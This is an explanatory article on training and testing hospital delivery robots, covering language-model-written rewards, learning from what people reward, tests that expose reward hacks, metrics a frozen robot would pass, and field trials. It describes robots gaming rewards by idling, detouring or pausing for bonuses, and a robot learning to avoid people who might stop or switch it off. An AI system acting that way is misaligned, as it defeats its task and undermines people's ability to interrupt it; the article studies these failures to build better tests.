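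But the measure of time that the robot spent in people's predicted paths rose from 4.2 to 7.7. In an easier version of the simulation, it nearly tripled, from 3.1 to 8.9. This may be because the rule used to screen the first candidates gave success and progress priority over collisions and left out intrusion. The language model improved what the researchers had prioritised, but people near the robot would have been less comfortable. Since the reward is readable code, an engineer could at least check it for bonuses that a robot might collect repeatedly without advancing its task. Zhao and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

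### Learning what people reward over time

Brennan and colleagues ask more broadly whether good conduct survives later training. They study an agent that repeatedly chooses between completing its task and following a rule, in an environment that copies the agents whose choice it rewards. They use *socialization* to mean the process by which an agent's choices come to reflect what people reward. Their work involves theory and small neural networks, but no robots.

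If fixed weights give the task any value at all, a valuable enough task outweighs the rule, even where people never accept breaking it. An agent that keeps count of what people reward doesn't have this weakness. In the simplest version, it chooses the task with probability

(1 + *k*)/(2 + *n*)

where *n* is how often the situation has come up and *k* is how often people rewarded the task. Suppose the bin robot has met 100 beds at doorways and staff rewarded it for giving way every time. It would then go first with a probability of 1/102, or about 1%.

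If the company then retrains the robot on delivery times alone, it will take 100 retraining encounters before the robot is as likely to go first as to give way, but it will probably go first at least once within the first 12. Neural networks that kept training on their whole history were similarly slow to change, breaking the rule 12% of the time after 21 contrary examples per situation. Comparable networks trained only on the newest examples broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four per situation. A company that retrains its robots for speed should therefore keep the old encounters with people in the training data.

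In the model, if people reward going first in 80% of cases, the best long-run strategy is to go first at random 80% of the time. This result would also make a poor norm for robots. It depends on the assumption that all copies face the same outcome and the unrewarded ones disappear. Hospitals don't replace their robots that way, and nobody could predict when a robot would give way if it did so at random. It would be better to find out what distinguishes the 20% of cases in which people don't reward going first.

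A robot trained through socialization also learns whatever behaviour people happen to reward. If pedestrians silently step aside, as they did in Seoul, and the robot treats silence as approval, it learns to keep going. Brennan and colleagues recommend a built-in prohibition when designers are sure that people never accept an action. Moving off while someone is holding the stop button would be one such action.

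### Tests that expose the hacks

A robot with either hack can pass ordinary tests, which check whether it arrives without hitting anyone. To expose a hack, testers have to change one thing about the people and watch what else changes. The four tests below would suit the bin robot.

| Test | Sound behaviour | Avoidance hack | Deference hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same delivery with and without a person | Nearly the same time and route | Another route, or no delivery | A stop whenever the person is there |
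| A short occupied route or a long empty one | The short route, unless passing would cost people more than the detour | The long route | The short route, with a stop |
| A colleague working beside the wall | A slow pass | A retreat | A wait until the colleague leaves |
| A person reaching for the stop button | Holding still | Moving away | Holding still |

In the first test, the person should sometimes stand behind a glass partition, where the robot can see them but its actions cannot affect them. If the robot behaves differently than it does when no one is there, it is responding to the mere presence of a person. HARP-Bench and RoboHD already include runs without people, which makes part of this comparison possible. Testers should also compare how the robot treats a person who wants a bin and one who wants to get past, because a robot that treats both alike has not learned why people approach.

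Testers learn more from the second test if they vary the length of the empty route. When both routes take 20 seconds, choosing the empty one is polite. If the robot still prefers it at 40 seconds, it is acting as though it loses more than 0.67 points for each second near a person. Testers can estimate this penalty without seeing the reward, which helps a hospital that is buying a robot.

To judge whether a pause helped, testers need to know what would have happened without it. In simulation, they can rerun the same encounter with the pause removed and compare how long the person takes. If the pause saved the person no time, it was wasted. This comparison works only if the simulated people react to the robot. With a real robot, testers can randomize whether it pauses or drives on wherever both are safe. They should also have the same person walk past repeatedly, since a robot that pauses just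 to collect a reward will do so every time.

The table's last row shows why one test isn't enough. A robot with a deference hack passes the stop-button test because it holds still when the button is pressed. To find out whether interruptions have changed what a robot learns, engineers can train two copies, one with frequent stops and one without, and then let both work undisturbed. The training has failed if the first copy avoids the corridor where people used to stop it, or if a copy that gets stuck on its task drives up to people who might switch it off.

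### Measures that an idle robot would pass

Several common measures reward a robot for doing nothing. The table compares a robot that freezes in the corridor with one that always takes the empty detour.

| Measure | Frozen robot | Robot that takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Passes | Passes |
| Share of time outside personal space | Usually passes | Passes |
| Comfort averaged over successful runs | Has no successful runs to score | Passes |
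| Success rate | Fails | Passes if the time limit allows |
| Success weighted by path length | Fails | Loses marks |
| Delay to people nearby | Fails only if it is in the way | Passes |
| Delivery time with people minus time without | Fails | Fails |

The share of time a robot spends outside people's personal space is especially easy to improve. A robot that spends 3 seconds of a 20-second trip close to someone scores 85%, but if it then stands in an empty storeroom for 40 seconds, its score rises to 95%. In one of the two sets of buildings that Ahmadi and colleagues used, the ORCA planner had the best score on this measure, 94%, but reached its goal in only 39% of runs. A planner that ignored people scored 92%, although it hit someone in 54% of runs.

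Success weighted by path length penalises detours but not waiting, so a robot that stands still for ten minutes on the shortest route can still get a full score if it arrives within the time limit. When Hirose and colleagues also weighted success by time, their robot's score fell from 0.89 to 0.69. Testers should report time-weighted success together with the delay to people, and include failed runs in both. The eight principles can't replace these figures, because a robot that wasn't there would violate hardly any of them.

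### What field trials add

Volunteers in a test do roughly what the researchers ask. Hirose and colleagues, for example, asked pedestrians to walk around the robot in their 15 test runs. Their data collection was closer to ordinary life, with two robots driving through university buildings for 75 hours over 24 days and encountering people more than 4,000 times. The first policy got worse as daylight faded, a fault that would not have appeared in a simulator with constant lighting. The team retrained the policy each evening on the day's data, and requests for remote help fell by 95.5% over five days.

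Those robots were gathering data and were deliberately rewarded during training for approaching people. The encounters show that a robot can work in occupied offices for weeks, but provide little evidence of how people would respond to one trained to be considerate. The robots worked only in office buildings, without the beds, wheelchairs and visitors that make a hospital difficult for a robot.

If a robot succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts in a field trial, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 75% to over 99%. Even after 4,000 encounters without a serious injury, the true injury rate could be as high as one in roughly 1,300 encounters, and a fleet of busy robots could have that many encounters within days. Protection against rare harms therefore still depends on the safety stop and its certification, but a trial of reasonable length can measure needless waits and detours because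 they happen far more often.

A hospital can also measure the baseline that Sun and colleagues had to calculate, by leaving the robot in its dock on randomly chosen days and comparing how long porters and beds take to get through the corridor with and without it. The trial should run for several weeks, because people change how they behave around a robot as they get used to it. If the company retrains the robot on its own records during that time, the hospital should track how many trips the robot makes through the occupied corridor. If that number falls while the corridor is no busier and nobody has been delayed there, the robot is probably learning to avoid people.
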